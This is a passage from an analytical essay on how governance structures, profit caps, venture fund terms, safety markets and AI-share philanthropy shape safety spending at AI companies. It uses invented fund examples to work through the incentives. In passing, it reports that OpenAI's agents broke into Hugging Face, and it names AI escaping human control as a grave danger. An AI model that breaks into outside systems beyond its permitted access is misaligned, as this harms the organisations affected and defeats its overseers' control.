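Anthropic's suppliers have no general vote but can influence the company in other ways. The chip maker AMD, for instance, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. Half of that money is still to come, and slower deployment would delay it. Anthropic also has about $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year after September 2026. Zinner notes that these contract rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

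Outsiders may also lack expertise. Weiss distinguishes directors who neglect a danger because safety costs money from directors who fail to recognise it. Removing directors' financial interest helps only with the first problem, and people outside a company usually know less about its products than the founders do. Anthropic's four trustees in October were a global health executive, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a national security expert and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

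Weiss also raises two objections to profit caps. One is that a cap has little effect on an investor that wants something other than profit from its shares. Microsoft, for example, obtained a licence to OpenAI's technology along with its stake. A technology company may also want early access to new models or a large customer for its cloud services.

Caps may also make owners less patient. An owner who can't benefit from a higher value later has little reason to give up value today. For example, the invented fund paid $8 million for a fifth of its AI company. A cap of 20 times that amount would limit the fund to $160 million, which it would reach if the company sold for $800 million. Suppose the company could either sell for that price today or spend two years making its product safer, with an even chance of then selling for $1.8 billion or $400 million.

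| | Sell now | Wait two years (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Fund without a cap | $160 million | $220 million |
| Fund with a cap of 20 times | $160 million | $120 million |

The capped fund prefers to sell now, because it bears the full loss if the safer product disappoints and gains nothing if it succeeds. But the cap also discourages reckless bets. In the earlier example without a cap, the fund preferred a risky expansion, worth an average of $10 million to it, over a sale that would certainly bring it $8 million. With the cap, the expansion would also be worth only $8 million, so the fund would no longer have a reason to push for it. OpenAI's original cap of 100 times the investment would have changed neither decision, because the fund would reach it only at a sale price of $4 billion.

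Finally, unusual structures can scare off investors and staff. Weiss argues that famous companies can withstand this but a typical AI startup may not, in which case society loses useful products as well as dangerous ones. In a summary for ECGI, a European research institute for corporate governance, Weiss suggests that these structures may be better at advertising a company's concern about safety than at enforcing safety.

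### What defenders can reply

Weiss examines the theory behind such structures, not their results, and accepts that two companies are too few for general conclusions. Defenders can point to cases where formal control mattered. OpenAI's 2024 plan would have ended the non-profit's control, and OpenAI retreated after critics appealed to two attorneys general, who had authority over the plan because a charity was involved. An ordinary startup could have made a similar change without anyone's permission.

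Investors' informal power also depends on how much cash a company has. Anthropic has well over $100 billion, so it can afford a three-month delay even if every investor objects, and the trust's directors have little reason to fear that the company will run out of money. A startup with $24 million could not resist its investors in the same way. Anthropic has more reason to worry about its suppliers than about its investors.

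The trust only needs enough expertise to choose suitable directors, who can then hire specialists. Anthropic said that one of the trust's choices, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry. That experience is relevant to deciding whether a product is ready for release, although drug trials and AI model tests have little in common technically.

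A profit cap can also reduce opposition to safety work once a company is very valuable. If the hypothetical AI company is worth $1 billion, spending $25 million on the tests and the delay lowers the fund's uncapped share from $200 million to $195 million. With a cap of $160 million, the fund receives $160 million either way, so it has no financial reason to object.

The two companies with these structures also received the highest grades in the AI Safety Index. That fits the defenders' view, but founders who worry about safety may have chosen both the structure and the safety spending. If so, the same structure might achieve little at another company. xAI also began as a benefit corporation, reportedly dropped that status in 2024, and received a failing grade.

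### Longer funds and delayed pay

Most AI startups have no trust or foundation, so it may be more practical to change the terms of the funds that invest in them. If a fund never had to sell its shares, the investors' result would move to −$21 million for the rare large harm and +$5 million for the likely moderate one. Holding the shares longer before selling would move the result part of the way toward those figures. The next table shows results in millions of dollars, using the earlier formula for q, in which a harm starts at any point in the three years after release and takes another 15 months to trace.

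| Investors sell after | q | Rare large harm | Likely moderate harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.25 | −22.5 | −6.25 |
| 3 years | 0.58 | −21.8 | −1.25 |
| 3 years and 3 months | 0.67 | −21.7 | 0 |
| 4 years and 3 months | 1 | −21 | +5 |

Holding their investment for fifteen more months is enough to make investors indifferent between running and skipping the tests for the likely moderate harm. A longer fund life allows a fund to wait but doesn't require it to. The manager of a 15-year fund can still sell after two years if the price is good. A minimum holding period would prevent such an early sale, but the limited partners would also have to wait for their money.

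Patience also depends on the return investors demand, which the table omits. Even a permanent owner who demanded 20 percent a year, as in the earlier discounting example, would reject the tests for the likely moderate harm if the liability were more than a year away. Extending a fund's life will therefore achieve little if its investors still expect ordinary venture returns.

Delaying the general partner's carried interest targets the person who makes the decisions. In the hypothetical fund, the general partner earned $28 million in carried interest. Suppose the fund's contract held half of that ($14 million) in an account for three years after the exit. The general partner would forfeit the money if it came to light that a model the company released while the fund owned shares had caused harm.

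For the likely moderate harm, the tests would cost the fund $1.25 million, a fifth of the investors' loss, and reduce the general partner's carried interest by $250,000. But they would also lower the chance of losing the $14 million by 22.5 percentage points, which is worth $3.15 million, so the general partner would now want them. For the rare large harm, the tests would reduce carried interest by $900,000 and the expected forfeit by only $210,000. The general partner would still oppose them, even if all of the carried interest were at risk.

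Unlike a law that reclaims exit proceeds, this term needs only a contract between the fund and its limited partners. Its weakness is that a manager with $14 million at stake has reason to dispute that the model caused the harm, or to hope that nobody finds out for three years.

### Conditions with and without a penalty

Limited partners can also make safety a condition of their investment. Large pension funds and endowments often negotiate a *side letter*, a separate agreement with the general partner, and some use it to keep their money out of tobacco or weapons. A side letter could also require the fund to press its AI companies to run certain safety tests, and halve the management fee for a year if a company releases a model without running them.

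In the invented fund, that penalty would be $1 million, more than the $250,000 or $900,000 of carried interest that the general partner saves when the company skips the tests. It works for both harms, even the rare large one, because it applies whenever the tests are skipped, whether or not a disaster follows. But the fund owns only a fifth of the company, and the founder may refuse. The company could also satisfy the condition with superficial tests.

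Limited partners would have to want such a condition even though the tests lower their returns from the fund. A pension fund that supplied a tenth of the venture fund's money would lose $360,000 on the tests for the rare large harm. If it also owned 1 percent of the businesses that would suffer the harm, the tests would save it $400,000. Large, diversified investors may therefore have a financial reason to ask for safety tests. But popular venture funds have enough willing investors that they can turn away those who make demands.

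The investor pledges made so far carry no such penalty. In November 2023, the non-profit Responsible Innovation Labs published voluntary Responsible AI commitments, and about 35 venture firms signed them. The firms agreed to encourage their companies to secure support from senior management, be open about their systems, forecast risks, test products and keep improving them. A firm that ignores its promise pays nothing and keeps its carried interest. The pledge may still help a partner who already wants to raise the subject with a founder, but it gives no incentive to a partner who expects to lose the deal by raising it.

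| Measure | Already in use | Version for AI harm, with no well-known example |
|---|---|---|
| Longer fund life | Open-ended funds, such as Sequoia Capital's since 2021, and some 20-year funds | A minimum holding period after a model's release |
| Delayed carried interest | Many funds repay limited partners first, and managers must return overpayments | Forfeiting carried interest if harm appears |
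| Conditions from limited partners | Side letters that exclude certain industries | Required safety tests, with a lower fee if a company skips them |
| Investor pledges | The Responsible AI commitments of 2023 | The same commitments with outside checks and a penalty |

The terms in the middle column mostly protect limited partners from losing money. They show that investors accept long waits and delayed pay when their own money is at stake, but not that they would do so to protect strangers.

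### Safety that customers will buy

Some venture funds invest in safety as a business. The Safe AI Fund, founded by Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup school Y Combinator, backs young companies that make AI safer or more secure. Its investments include Lucid Computing, which proves to customers where in the world their AI system is running, and Chimera Cybersecurity, which defends small businesses against attacks. It also owns part of AIUC, the AI insurer that employs Trout.

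Ralston's *How profits can drive AI safety* compares this market to cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that helps people trust the internet enough to use it. The comparison works for products that protect their buyer. A bank will pay for software that stops an AI agent from leaking its customers' data, and an online shop will pay to check that a customer is a real person. But the bank will pay less, or nothing, to prevent fraud against other banks' customers.

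Ralston acknowledges that the profit motive is unlikely to solve some of the gravest dangers, including AI systems that escape human control, surveillance that keeps an authoritarian government in power, and the loss of a shared sense of what is real. No single customer can buy protection from these for itself, and everyone else would benefit without paying. Ralston wants public investment and international cooperation to address them. Research into how models work internally is a mixed case, because a developer may pay for it if it improves the product but cannot easily charge others for the knowledge.

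A safety company with venture funding also has the usual incentives of a startup. Its investors want one very large success, so they may steer it towards businesses with big budgets and away from a small market such as tests for biological weapons. They also need an exit, and the most likely buyer might be an AI developer, which could keep the tool for itself.

Buyers can create a market for a product before it exists by promising to buy it. In 2009, governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, and in 2022 a group of companies led by Stripe promised $925 million for removing carbon dioxide from the air. No well-known commitment of that size exists for AI safety tools.

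Such a promise could solve a bargaining problem. Suppose a startup needs $20 million to develop a tool that detects AI-assisted fraud, and five banks would each gain $6 million from using it. Once the startup has spent the money, each bank can offer far less than $6 million, because the startup would rather accept a low price than sell nothing. Investors who foresee this won't finance the tool. If the banks instead sign contracts in advance to pay $5 million each for a tool that passes an agreed test, the startup can expect $25 million and go ahead.

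The contract needs a test that measures real protection, which is easier to write for fraud detection than for controlling future models. The buyers must also want the result. Banks might sign because they lose money to fraud, but the buyer of protection against rare disasters would probably have to be a government or a charity.

### When AI shares pay for safety research

Charities already pay for much of the safety research that customers do not buy, and a growing part of their money comes from AI companies. Anthropic's seven founders have each promised to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic shares. Each founder held about 240 million shares, so at the offer price of $83 the promises were worth about $112 billion in total. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a fund for public benefit. Those shares were worth another $70 billion at the same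 price.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, who runs the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Berger's estimate covers all causes, not only AI safety, and assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, which so far only Anthropic has done. Since donors can give more once they can sell their shares, much of this money would arrive only after the investors' exit.

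The sums are large enough to create a conflict of interest. A $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, a non-profit that OpenAI brought in to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on their share prices. If a critical report lowered Anthropic's share price by 5 percent, the company's public benefit fund alone would lose about $3.5 billion. A researcher who hopes for a grant from that fund might hesitate to publish, even if nobody at Anthropic asked them not to.

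A serious accident could also make more safety research urgent while wiping out part of the wealth meant to pay for it. Charities can reduce this risk by selling AI shares early and buying a mix of other investments, though they then miss any later gains in those shares. Paying grants several years in advance would protect researchers from a sudden fall in the share price. Letting people without AI shares choose grants would make it easier to fund critics.
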